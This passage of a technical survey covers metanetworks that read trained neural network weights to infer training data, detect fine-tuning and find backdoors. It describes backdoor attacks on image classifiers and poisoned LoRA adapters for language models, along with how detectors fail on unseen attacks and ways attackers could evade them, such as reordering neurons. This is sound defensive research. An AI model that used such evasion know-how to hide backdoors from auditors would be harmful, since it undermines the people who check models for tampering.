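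Suppose that dimensions 1 and 2 belong to one head and dimensions 3 and 4 to another, and that they contribute 3, 1, 0 and 2 to the scores for a pair of tokens. The heads' scores are then 4 and 2. Swapping dimensions 2 and 3 makes both scores 3, and because each head processes its scores separately, the output generally changes. The old graph looks the same before and after the swap. However, reordering a head's query and key dimensions but not its value dimensions doesn't change the output, yet it alters the graph, because one node represents a query, a key and a value dimension.

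Lim and colleagues suggested labelling each node with its head's number. That would block the false exchanges, but reordering whole heads would then change the graph. Knyazev and colleagues improved on this in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (2024) by adding one node per head, joined to all of that head's dimensions, and using separate nodes for the query-key and value-output dimensions. Their graph handles reorderings within the blocks correctly but does not cover the general linear symmetry.

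In GMT-GL, one of two versions of GMT, the residual stream is a row of d nodes, and each head has its own copy of that row. The edges from the stream to the copy carry the entries of W^q(W^k)ᵀ, and the edges from the copy to the next stage of the stream carry the entries of W^vW^O. Any inserted G cancels in these products, so the graph does not depend on it.

Two additions prevent false exchanges:

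- *Coupling edges* carry no weight and join nodes with the same index. One of them links position 5 of the stream to position 5 of every head's copy, and another links it to position 5 of the next stage, so all of these have to move together. Coupling edges also join each token's node at the embedding to its node at the unembedding.
- A *head node* joins all d nodes of one head's copy. Without it, position 5 of one head could change places with position 5 of another while the remaining positions stayed put.

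GMT-P gives each weight its own edge instead. The path through a head runs from the stream to d_k query-key nodes, then to the head's copy of the stream, then to d_v value nodes, and back to the stream. This version respects an inserted G only if G is a reordering. It needs no head nodes, because the query-key nodes connect only to their own head's copy.

### What the products cost

With a model width of 512 and a head dimension of 64, the query and key matrices of one head hold 2 × 512 × 64 = 65,536 weights. Their product has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, four times as many. A layer of this width has eight such heads, so an attention layer with 1,048,576 weights needs 4,194,304 weighted edges in GMT-GL, 3,145,728 more than in GMT-P.

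When the heads divide the width evenly, this ratio is half the number of heads. The models in the GMT experiments have at most four heads, so the products at most double the number of edges in an attention layer. With 32 heads of dimension 128 at a width of 4,096, there would be 16 times as many edges as weights.

An edge in GMT-GL may also combine many weights, so GMT-GL can't identify which of them have changed. Only GMT-P can do the third task.

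### Isomorphic graphs and what a GNN can tell apart

Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other, with all features and edges matching. Wolanowsky and colleagues proved that two sets of weights for the same architecture give isomorphic GMT-GL graphs exactly when an element of the symmetry group relates them. Proving that isomorphic graphs come from related weights requires full-rank attention matrices, because otherwise the product does not determine its factors up to a G. The same theorem holds for GMT-P without any condition on rank, using the smaller group in which every G is a reordering.

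This result guarantees that any GNN treats the covered rewritings alike, and that the graph loses no information except the choice between them. But a GNN may not use all that information, since message passing gives identical results for some non-isomorphic graphs. For example, if all nodes and edges have identical features, message passing can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate rings of three, because every node has two identical neighbours in both. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that GMT can distinguish two models that compute different functions.

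### Predicting the mixture of training texts

For the first task, Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 3,000 character-level language models from scratch. The models have 91,456 to 149,568 parameters, three or five blocks, and one, two or four heads. Each learned from its own mixture of Shakespeare, simple children's stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia, with proportions drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures. Every model saw the same amount of text, so the amount could not reveal the mixture. Each started from a different random seed.

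The metanetwork must predict the three proportions. The table gives the average error per proportion and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predicted and true proportions differ and is 0 when they match. All the graph readers use the same GNN with three rounds of message passing, so they differ only in the graph.

| Reader | KL divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|
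| Always guessing one third each | 0.265 | 0.198 |
| Plain MLP | 0.264 | 0.195 |
| Plain MLP with randomly rewritten copies | 0.272 | 0.199 |
| Weights as an unordered set | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Older attention graph | 0.170 | 0.144 |
| GMT-P | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The first row is the expected score of a constant guess, given how the experiment drew its mixtures. The three readers of flat weights did no better, so they learned essentially nothing. On the accuracy-ranking task, by contrast, a plain MLP came close to Transformer-NFN.

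GMT's KL divergence was about a quarter lower than the older graph's, but its estimates are still rough. With an average error of 0.12, it might typically estimate 38% or 62% for a model trained on 50% Wikipedia.

The two versions of GMT scored the same within seed-to-seed variation. Treating the general linear symmetry exactly brought no visible gain here, so the improvement over the older graph must come from parts both versions share, such as the correct grouping of heads and the coupling edges.

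One of those shared parts is the token embedding, which the older graph leaves out. To test whether this explained the gap, Wolanowsky and colleagues removed the embedding and unembedding matrices from every reader's input. All the readers got worse, so these matrices carry evidence about the training texts. But GMT kept a clear lead at every training-set size they tried. The older graph without these matrices stopped improving as the number of training models grew.

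Transformer-NFN can read only one architecture, so its test used a subset of 500 models with the same design. Its KL divergence was 0.294, worse than the constant guess, while both versions of GMT reached 0.204. This may understate what Transformer-NFN can do, because the version tested had one equivariant layer with a single channel, whereas Tran and colleagues had tried between 3 and 15 channels and trained on many times more models.

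### Detecting fine-tuning

The second dataset has 4,000 models with 3.8 to 5.1 million parameters and six blocks each, all trained on Shakespeare. Wolanowsky and colleagues fine-tuned a random half of them on Wikipedia using LoRA, a common method that keeps the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product, here of rank 4, is added to it. Each model has 24 matrices that LoRA could adapt, and for each fine-tuned model they tossed a coin to decide whether to adapt each one. After training, they merged the additions into the weights, so the fine-tuned models have the same format as the others.

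No original model appears in both its untouched and fine-tuned forms, so the metanetwork has to detect fine-tuning from a single set of weights.

| Reader | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 0.624 | 50.0% |
| Plain MLP with randomly rewritten copies | 0.589 | 50.0% |
| Weights as an unordered set | 0.578 | 50.0% |
| Older attention graph | 0.936 | 83.7% |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 84.8% |
| GMT-GL | 0.956 | 86.1% |

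The flat readers put every model in the same class, although their AUROC shows a faint signal in their scores. GMT-GL did best, even though its large graphs limited it to 130 passes through the training data instead of 400. It beat the older graph by 2.4 percentage points, but the experiment was not repeated, so it is unclear how much of that lead could be chance.

The older graph also does well, so most of the success doesn't depend on GMT's more exact symmetries. Some of it might not depend on a graph at all, since a rank-4 addition might well show up in simple statistics of each matrix. The comparison doesn't test this because it leaves out StatNN. Every fine-tuned model also went through nearly the same procedure, with the same rank, learning rate and new corpus. A detector could learn to recognize this procedure and miss a model fine-tuned differently.

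### Locating the changed weights

The third task, which reuses the fine-tuned models, is to predict whether fine-tuning changed each weight. The main score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, so a reader can't score well by always choosing the more common class. GMT-P scored 0.952 and the older graph 0.904, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.974. GMT-P thus made half as many errors, 4.8% instead of 9.6%. Its advantage is much clearer here than in detecting whether any fine-tuning had taken place.

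Merging a LoRA addition changes nearly every weight in a matrix, so the weights in a matrix nearly always share the same correct label. In effect, the metanetwork has to identify which of 24 matrices changed, and it can pool evidence from many thousands of weights to judge each one. Finding a few edited weights in an otherwise unchanged matrix would be a different and probably harder problem.

The plain MLP and the unordered-set reader each had a macro-F1 of 0.431 and an accuracy of 75.9%, exactly the scores a reader would get by labeling every weight unchanged if 75.9% of them were. The MLP with rewritten copies did somewhat better, with a macro-F1 of 0.526 and an AUROC of 0.780. However, these figures don't seem to come from the same test set as those of the graph readers. The graph readers' macro-F1 equals their accuracy to four digits, which at such high accuracy requires roughly equal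 numbers of changed and unchanged weights. The flat readers' test may also have included models without any fine-tuning, which could explain the difference. The comparison between GMT-P and the older graph does not have this problem.

### The distance to a provenance audit

Wolanowsky and colleagues describe their tasks as small-scale proxies for auditing questions, and they expect much larger models to need specially designed graph-learning methods. The memory requirement supports that expectation. With 64 numbers per edge, GMT-P would need about 1.8 terabytes to store one copy of the edge features for a model with 7 billion parameters, a common size for open releases. Each GPU in the experiments has 48 gigabytes. Such a model is also about 1,600 times the size of the average model in the fine-tuning dataset and 58,000 times the average in the corpus dataset.

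Getting training examples would be an even greater obstacle, because it is impractical to train thousands of 7-billion-parameter models just to teach an auditing tool. GMT can read networks of any depth and width, so it could be trained on small models and applied to large ones, but the experiments don't test this. They also fix the three possible corpora in advance, whereas a released model's training data comes from many sources that the auditor may not know.

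Some methods can infer more because they use more than the suspect model's weights. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the mixture of classes in the data used to fine-tune BERT and GPT-2 Small, two language models with over 100 million parameters each. The method needs the model before fine-tuning and labelled examples from every candidate class. It blends the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to create intermediate models, then measures how strongly each class's examples would push the blend towards the fine-tuned model. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for a constant guess. Estimates based on the model's behaviour on individual examples had errors of 0.063 and 0.141. GMT's experiments have no comparable baseline that runs the language model on samples of Shakespeare and Wikipedia, although anyone with the weights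 could run one.

Having the original model also makes fine-tuning much easier to detect. If the supplier has not rewritten the weights, the auditor can subtract the original weights from the supplied ones to see which matrices changed. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that differences are also easier for a learned reader to interpret. Its reader used the change from the shared original to predict which image classes a fine-tuned ResNet had learned from, and was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method that reads the weights themselves.

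The auditor often doesn't know which original to use. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on the Hugging Face Hub, a large public repository, have no documented parent. Tools for identifying the parent already work on full-sized language models without a metanetwork. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tests one such method on more than 110 pairs of open-weight language models.

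*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), like GMT-GL, reads products of matrices because rewritings cancel in them. The method multiplies the matrices within each block, removes a component that even independently trained models share, and measures how similar the remainders are in two models. Reordering or rescaling hidden neurons doesn't change the resulting score. The method correctly classified three models as relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven others with the same architecture as unrelated. But it only establishes common ancestry between two models of equal depth and width, and doesn't identify the data either was trained on.

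GMT's symmetry group also doesn't match many current language models, because it leaves out rotary position embeddings. These rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, which places a rotation between W^q and W^k. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proved that G then preserves the function only if it rotates and rescales each pair of dimensions separately. For a head of dimension 64, this leaves G with 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. GMT-GL would give the same graph to two heads that have equal products W^q(W^k)ᵀ but compute different functions. GMT-P would make a similar mistake when dimensions from different pairs are swapped. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry, so only the query-key part of each graph would need a new design.

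## Reading larger vision models: accuracy, robustness and backdoors

The language models in GMT's experiments have at most about 5 million parameters. In November 2026 Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, who had earlier built ScaleGMN, published *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. It describes H-GMN, a graph metanetwork that takes trained image classifiers of up to 86 million parameters as input. H-GMN usually runs one round of message passing on the full parameter graph, then merges the nodes into larger groups and does the remaining computation on much smaller graphs. One of its test tasks, backdoor detection, is closer to a real audit than any task earlier graph metanetworks were tested on.

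### Merging neurons into heads, layers and blocks

A pooling step replaces a group of nodes with a single node. It computes the new node's features by passing the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the old nodes' features through a small MLP. It merges all the edges between two groups into one edge in the same way. The input network's architecture determines the groups, so H-GMN doesn't have to learn them.

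In a ResNet, the first pooling step turns each layer into one node and each weight matrix into one edge. The second step merges the layers of each residual block. A transformer has an extra pooling level because its attention neurons merge into heads, which then merge into layers.

Pooling before any message passing loses information, because the two-neuron network and its incorrect swap have the same per-layer statistics. After one round of message passing with the rule used earlier, the output node holds 18 for settings A and B and 8 for the incorrect swap, and pooling keeps that difference. H-GMN can therefore record which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing weight only in the round before pooling.

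Two older designs are special cases of H-GMN. Without pooling, it is an ordinary graph metanetwork, which Kalogeropoulos and colleagues call a flat GMN. If it skips message passing and pools with fixed statistics, it is essentially StatNN. A version that also reverses the pooling can edit weights, for instance to repair a pruned network.

### Which symmetries survive

The mean, maximum and standard deviation of a layer don't depend on the order of its neurons. Once the first pooling step has merged a ResNet layer into these statistics, the neuron permutations have *collapsed*, meaning there is nothing left to reorder. Later steps can therefore treat the layers differently without breaking the symmetry. For example, H-GMN merges a residual block by joining the features of its layers end to end.

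In a transformer, the first step removes the effect of reordering within each head, but whole heads can still be reordered. H-GMN therefore continues with message passing, which is equivariant to the order of the heads, until the second step merges them. Layers are not interchangeable, so each has its own label.

The parameter graph gives each attention head its own query-key nodes and value nodes. Edges without weights join the two sets, so they must move together when heads swap places. This covers the permutations of an attention layer but not its general linear symmetry. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that pooling could also respect rescaling, but they tested only permutations. H-GMN may therefore be vulnerable to deliberately rewritten weights, like the earlier permutation-only readers.

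### What each level costs

Take an input network with L layers of width d, which has about Ld² weights. A flat GMN with K rounds and w features per edge needs memory proportional to Ld²Kw. For an H-GMN with k₁ rounds on the neuron graph and k₂ on the layer graph, using w₁ and w₂ features, the corresponding figure is

Ld²(k₁ + 1)w₁ + Lk₂w₂.

The formulas for time are the same except that w, w₁ and w₂ are squared. The large factor d² multiplies only the rounds on the neuron graph, so extra rounds on the layer graph add almost no time or memory. With 10 layers of width 1,000 and 64 features throughout, eight flat rounds require storing about 5.1 billion numbers. One neuron round followed by seven layer rounds requires about 1.3 billion, of which the seven layer rounds account for only 4,480.

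The graphs from the experiments show how much smaller the later levels are:

| Level | ResNet-18: nodes | ResNet-18: edges | Vision transformer: nodes | Vision transformer: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,125 | 1,405,184 | 46,951 | 19,817,472 |
| Heads | – | – | 208 | 363 |
| Layers | 43 | 50 | 88 | 123 |
| Residual blocks | 10 | 9 | – | – |

The ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters but far fewer edges, because one edge holds a whole filter. The transformer has about 21.7 million parameters and slightly fewer edges, because each query weight shares an edge with the matching key weight.

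The 363 edges come from the transformer's 12 blocks, which have 30 edges each, plus one edge each for the patch embedding, the last normalisation layer and the classification layer. Each block has six heads with four edges each, which makes 24, and the normalisation layers, feed-forward matrices and residual connections add six more. Merging the heads reduces those 24 edges to four, which leaves 10 edges per block and a total of 12 × 10 + 3 = 123.

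On a GPU with 64 GB of memory, a flat GMN could train on ResNet-18s with at most three rounds, while H-GMN's memory use barely changed up to 17 rounds. On the transformer, one round of the flat GMN took 51.8 GiB, and two rounds did not fit. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also replaced the neuron-level round with a row-column layer, a relative of the four-number layer. With this change, a three-level H-GMN needed 13.2 GiB and was the only version that could read an 86-million-parameter transformer on one GPU.

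Every version has to process every weight at least once, so memory use grows in proportion to the input network's size. At that rate, reading a model with a billion parameters would take roughly 600 GiB.

### A task with a known answer

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues first chose a property that they could calculate exactly from the weights, an upper bound on the network's *Lipschitz constant*. This constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of successive layers gives the bound. For a residual block, we add the stretching factor of the skip connection to the product for the main path.

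Suppose the first layer has a factor of 2 and the last a factor of 0.5. Between them are two blocks with plain skip connections. The layers in one block have factors of 1.5 and 2, and those in the other have factors of 1 and 2. The blocks contribute 1 + 1.5·2 = 4 and 1 + 1·2 = 3, so the estimate is 2·4·3·0.5 = 12. For convolutions this calculation isn't a guaranteed bound, and the paper treats it as a proxy.

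A three-level H-GMN predicted this number about as well as a flat GMN trained on five times as much data, when both had the same number of parameters and used three rounds. This advantage was expected because the task was designed to favor a reader that works through layers and blocks. The proxy can also be computed directly from its formula, without a metanetwork.

### Ranking networks by accuracy

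For the main experiments, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 1,600 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with varied learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seeds. They also fine-tuned 728 vision transformers on CIFAR-100, starting from five different pretrained networks, or *backbones*. Each run supplied five checkpoints, and all checkpoints from one run went into the same split of the data. A third zoo contains about 1,000 transformers of different sizes. The table gives Kendall's tau for ranking networks by accuracy:

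| Reader | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, all training data | Transformers, one architecture | Transformers, unseen architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | – | – |
| Flat GMN | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| H-GMN, 2 levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.862 | – |
| H-GMN, 3 levels | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.927 | – |
| H-GMN, 2 levels, row-column | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.863 |
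| H-GMN, 3 levels, row-column | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.849 |

When trained on all the ResNet data, H-GMN and the flat GMN perform equally well. When trained on a tenth of it (about 560 checkpoints), the best H-GMN ranks 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13% for the flat GMN and 16% for StatNN.

On the transformers, StatNN beats the flat GMN, and on the single-architecture zoo it also beats the plain two-level H-GMN. The flat GMN was at a disadvantage there because only one round fitted in memory, so information could not travel beyond neighbouring layers. On the much smaller digit transformers of Tran and colleagues, where deeper versions do fit, going from two rounds to eight raised the flat GMN's tau from 0.856 to 0.916. H-GMN scored 0.919 and trained in less than half the time. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from carrying information across a whole network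 with little computation. Extra parameters don't explain the advantage, since an H-GMN cut down to the flat GMN's size still scored 0.936 on the larger transformers, although that was a single run.

In another test, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed the neuron-level round, so that pooling came first. This version cannot distinguish the two-neuron network from its incorrect swap, but on the ResNets it scored 0.851 with a tenth of the data and 0.898 with all of it, matching the full three-level version within noise. Ranking these networks by accuracy evidently requires only the mix of filters in each layer and some processing of how the layers fit together. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that a metanetwork represents what individual neurons do.

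The scores also depend heavily on whether the backbone was seen in training. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues left one of the five backbones out of training, H-GMN's tau was 0.203 on networks fine-tuned from it, compared with 0.885 on test networks from the other four. On the held-out backbone, the flat GMN scored 0.109 and StatNN 0.003, and none of the three predicted accuracies better than a constant guess. A reader trained on fine-tuned versions of a few backbones seems to be of little use on a new one.

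H-GMN's tau also fell, to 0.207, when it was trained on transformers with at most 48 million parameters and tested on ones with 60 to 86 million. The flat GMN's tau fell to 0.079, and StatNN did best at 0.445. The larger transformers were also far more accurate than most of the training examples, so the test required extrapolation in both size and accuracy. H-GMN consistently underestimated their accuracy.

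### SANE: weights cut into tokens

SANE scored worst on the ResNets. It belongs to a line of work that gives up built-in symmetry for a simple, general input format. Introduced in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024), SANE treats a network as a long sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats a text. It reshapes each layer's weights into a matrix with one row per output channel and cuts the matrix into pieces of equal length. A ResNet-18 becomes about 50,000 tokens of 288 numbers each.

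One transformer (the encoder) compresses each token into 128 numbers, and a second (the decoder) tries to reconstruct the original weights from them. This training needs no labels. SANE trains on short windows of the sequence, 256 or 512 tokens at a time for ResNet-18s, so the whole network never has to fit in memory. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) points out that the same SANE can therefore handle sequences from networks of different sizes and architectures. A small separate model then learns to predict properties such as accuracy from the compressed tokens.

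This design does not ensure that SANE gives the same answer when neurons are reordered, so SANE relies on two substitutes. One is a training objective that pulls together the representations of altered copies of the same network. According to *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), the alterations include permutations, added noise and masking. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) describes the other, which is to align every network to a common reference beforehand. Navon and colleagues had tested reordered copies and alignment on small INRs, where both helped but performed much worse than an equivariant design.

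SANE reached a tau of 0.633, against 0.900 for the flat GMN. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute SANE's lower score mainly to a training set about a fifth the size of the one Schürholt and colleagues used, so the gap is not clear evidence that ignoring symmetry lowers the score. In the low-data columns, SANE had some help because its encoder had already trained on the full set without labels. The comparison suggests that SANE needs more networks than a graph metanetwork to do well, which matters when each example is an entire trained ResNet. How the two would compare with plenty of data remains open.

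### Robustness to corrupted images

A classifier that does well on clean photographs may fail on blurred or noisy ones. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measured each network's errors on 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, divided them by the errors of a fixed reference network, and averaged the results over the 19 kinds. The metanetworks had to predict this *mean corruption error* from each network's weights.

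| Reader (Kendall's tau) | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-18, all | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| SANE | 0.586 | 0.614 | 0.632 | – |
| Flat GMN | 0.808 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| H-GMN, 2 levels | 0.798 | 0.861 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| H-GMN, 3 levels | 0.831 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.932 |
| H-GMN, 2 levels, row-column | 0.783 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.938 |
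| H-GMN, 3 levels, row-column | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.914 |

On the ResNets, simple layer statistics work as well as any other method. StatNN ranks networks best when data is scarce, and with all the data it trails the best H-GMN by only 0.006. The only larger lead over StatNN is 0.882 against 0.864, from an H-GMN version that scored lower with twice as many training examples, so gaps of that size may well be noise. On the transformers, H-GMN has a real advantage, misordering about 3% of pairs compared with 5% for StatNN.

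### Detecting backdoors

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18s for each of three published attacks. Each attack adds a trigger to some training images and relabels them as a target class. The trigger is a visible mark in BadNets, a fainter version of that mark in Blended, and a slight warping of the whole image in WaNet. They trained a separate detector for each attack to distinguish backdoored from clean networks. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three runs except for the flat graph transformer, which had one.

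| Detector | Visible mark | Faint mark | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat GMN | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Flat graph transformer | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| H-GMN, 2 levels | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| H-GMN, 2 levels, graph transformer on the layer graph | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The best H-GMN uses a graph transformer on the layer graph, which lets distant layers exchange information directly. It is nearly perfect on every attack. In a combined task that also required identifying which attack, if any, had been used on a network, it was right 98.4% of the time.

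The flat GMN failed on the two less conspicuous triggers. On the faint mark it flagged every network as poisoned, so its accuracy was 9.2%. The flat graph transformer, which has a stronger layer, failed on the same two attacks. The plain H-GMN was inconsistent on the visible mark, with a standard deviation of 0.122 in AUROC across runs.

StatNN nearly solves the task using simple layer statistics, on the same attacks that defeat the flat GMN. H-GMN improves on it most in the number of backdoors it catches. At the decision thresholds the detectors used, StatNN found 77.5% of the networks poisoned with the visible mark and H-GMN found 99.2%. The samples are small, however. Judging from the flat GMN's 9.2%, the test set for the faint mark contains only about two dozen poisoned training runs.

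### Clean and poisoned twins

A detector could do well on such a zoo by picking up a difference unrelated to the backdoor, such as a different learning rate for the poisoned networks. To prevent this, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues paired every poisoned network with a clean twin that has the same architecture, training settings, random seed and checkpoint schedule. Only the training images and their labels differ. Twins always go into the same split, so a detector is never tested on the twin of a network it was trained on.

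This careful design shows that the scores reflect something the poisoning did to the weights, but not that the detectors recognise a trigger. The attacks altered between 5% and 50% of the training images and gave them all the same label. Each CIFAR-10 class normally makes up 10% of the images, so the target class grows to 14.5% when 5% are poisoned and to 55% when 50% are. A network trained on such unbalanced labels might have unusual weights even without a trigger. Networks trained on the same relabelled images without the triggers would have separated the two explanations, but the zoo contains none.

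The matched recipes also make the clean networks more uniform than those an auditor would encounter. A network from an unknown supplier may look unusual for many reasons other than a backdoor. Given the results on the unseen backbone, it would be unwise to assume that these detectors also work on networks trained differently. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn against treating a detection result as a guarantee that a model is safe.

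### What TrojAI learned from weight analysis

In the experiments above, each detector was tested on an attack it had been trained on. A real attacker could use a different one. The longest record of testing under harder conditions comes from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Teams submitted detectors, which a US standards agency ran on a new hidden collection of networks in each round.

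One team used weight statistics similar to StatNN's, along with matrix norms and singular values. Their method had an AUROC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware classifiers but 0.72 in a third. It scored 0.99 and 0.95 on game-playing agents, 0.95 on language processing and 0.75 on object detection.

Another team fed the raw weights to a logistic regression, and its results show when neuron order matters. The team compared weights in their original order with weights sorted by size within each array. Sorting removes any effect of neuron order.

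| Networks | Starting weights | AUROC, original order | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs for digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Transformers for traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNets for street scenes | Usually pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Transformers for street scenes | Usually pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps a great deal when every network starts from its own random weights, but it only discards information when the networks were fine-tuned from the same network, because their neurons stay in comparable positions. However, Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could easily reorder the neurons, which would defeat a detector that relies on their positions.

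A third team built a permutation-invariant reader closer to the metanetworks covered so far. On one round of small malware classifiers, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 from raw weights, while a version that read histograms of weights and eigenvalues reached 0.67. The team could not extend the approach to most other rounds because the features for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 GB of memory. The team's invariant detectors often scored below the leading entries.

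Some evidence suggests why simple weight statistics can reveal a backdoor. A backdoor that sends any triggered input to one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that class's row of the final layer, since that class must cover a much wider range of features than the others. These weights might also be part of what StatNN detects in the poisoned ResNets.

With the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection from weight statistics became less accurate as networks grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues add that larger networks also yield more features, which require more training examples, so size may not be the whole cause. By the later rounds, trigger inversion was usually the most successful approach. It runs the network and searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. This takes far more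 computation than reading weights, but it produces a candidate trigger that a person can examine, whereas a weight reader gives only a score.

### Attacks that were not in the training set

TrojAI's evidence on unfamiliar attacks is mixed. The team that sorted weights also trained detectors on small clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested them on classifiers with another, reaching an AUROC as high as 0.99. This result is encouraging but covers only a narrow change, since the test involved two triggers and two small architectures.

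Larger changes hurt detection more. The programme's evaluators took detectors from three early image-classification rounds and tested each on networks from the other two rounds. Many that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, although some teams' later entries transferred better. Some of these detectors used methods other than weight analysis. The evaluators also tested detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official tests. On question-answering models, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 AUROC. On large language models, four detectors with perfect official scores all did worse, by varying amounts, and one fell close to guessing, though only 12 weakly backdoored models were available.

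*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, August 2026) measures the gap more directly. It inspects adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people download to fine-tune a language model. For a LoRA adapter, it multiplies the two thin matrices, splits the product by attention head and summarises the singular values of each part. Like the products in GMT-GL, these values are invariant to the general linear symmetry. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

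| Test adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attacks and adapter types seen in training | 0.999 |
| One of four text-classification attacks left out | 0.910 to 0.989 |
| An attack on instruction-following models left out | 0.635 |
| One adapter method (AdaLoRA) left out | 0.263 |

For the second row, training used only the other three attacks on the same news dataset. A detector that reads the raw adapter weights scored between 0.802 and 0.884 in that test, so the compact summaries seem to transfer better. The AUROC of 0.263 in the last row means that the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. An auditor could not detect this failure without labelled examples of the new adapter type. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately gives an adapter ordinary-looking singular values.

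## Editing weights: what has been done and what is provably possible

A detector can flag a suspicious network but cannot repair it. For a repair, a metanetwork has to output a number for every weight and bias of the input network. Most editors treat these numbers as a correction:

θ′ = θ + γF(θ).

The metanetwork F changes the original weights θ to θ′ = θ + γF(θ), where γ is a learned number that starts out small, so an untrained editor changes little. Because F is equivariant, editing a reordered copy gθ gives gθ + γgF(θ) = gθ′. This is the edited original with its neurons reordered, so the two edited networks compute the same function.

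### Thickening a digit through its weights

Zhou and colleagues introduced the standard editing benchmark in 2023. The metanetwork reads an INR of an MNIST digit and has to change the weights so that the INR encodes the same digit with thicker strokes. The training data contains no correct edited weights, and no single correct answer exists, since many weight settings encode the same picture. The loss therefore compares pictures. Training runs the edited INR at every pixel position p and averages the squared error

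(f_θ′(p) − T(p))²,

where f_θ′ is the function that the edited INR computes and T is the thickened picture. The gradient of this error passes back through the edited INR to the metanetwork that produced its weights.

Anyone could get the same result by drawing the picture, thickening it and training a new INR. The task is useful as a test because researchers can compute the right picture for every network. The table gives the mean squared error on test digits:

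| Metanetwork | Error |
|---|---|
| NFT | 0.0510 |
| NFN, all neurons | 0.0255 |
| DWSNets | 0.0229 |
| NG-GNN with 64 probes | 0.0206 |
| GMN | 0.0196 |
| ScaleGMN-B | 0.0189 |
| NG-T with 64 probes | 0.0175 |
| ScaleGMN combined with a reader of gradients | 0.0160 |

The last row is a 2026 system by Gelberg and colleagues. NFTs did worst, with more than twice the error of DWSNets, although INR2Array's NFT encoder had led the 2023 results on classifying INRs. Scores alone can't show whether a weak editor trained badly or whether its design prevents it from making the right edit.

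### Four kinds of target

*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) works out which targets these metanetworks can represent. It classifies targets by what they depend on and what the metanetwork must output. A "label" here is any fixed list of numbers.

| Target | Examples | Can metanetworks represent every such target? |
|---|---|---|
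| Function to label | A classifier's accuracy, the digit an INR encodes | Yes |
| Weights to label | The sum of squared weights, the curvature of the loss | Yes, if biases are distinct |
| Function to function | Thickening a digit, adapting a classifier to new photographs | Only if the architecture is also large enough |
| Weights to weights | Pruning masks, optimiser updates | Yes, if biases are distinct |

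Networks that compute the same function can have different sums of squared weights. The neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 adds 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 to the sum. Its tripled copy, (6, −3, 1), adds 46 but has the same effect on the network's outputs. Accuracy depends only on those outputs, so it is the same with either neuron.

Metanetworks are *universal* for a class of targets if they can approximate every continuous target in that class. That is, for any tolerance ε, some metanetwork stays within ε of the target for every input network in a closed and bounded set of weights. For function-to-function targets, the error is the largest gap, over all inputs x, between the desired function's output and the edited network's output.

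### Equal power and unequal scores

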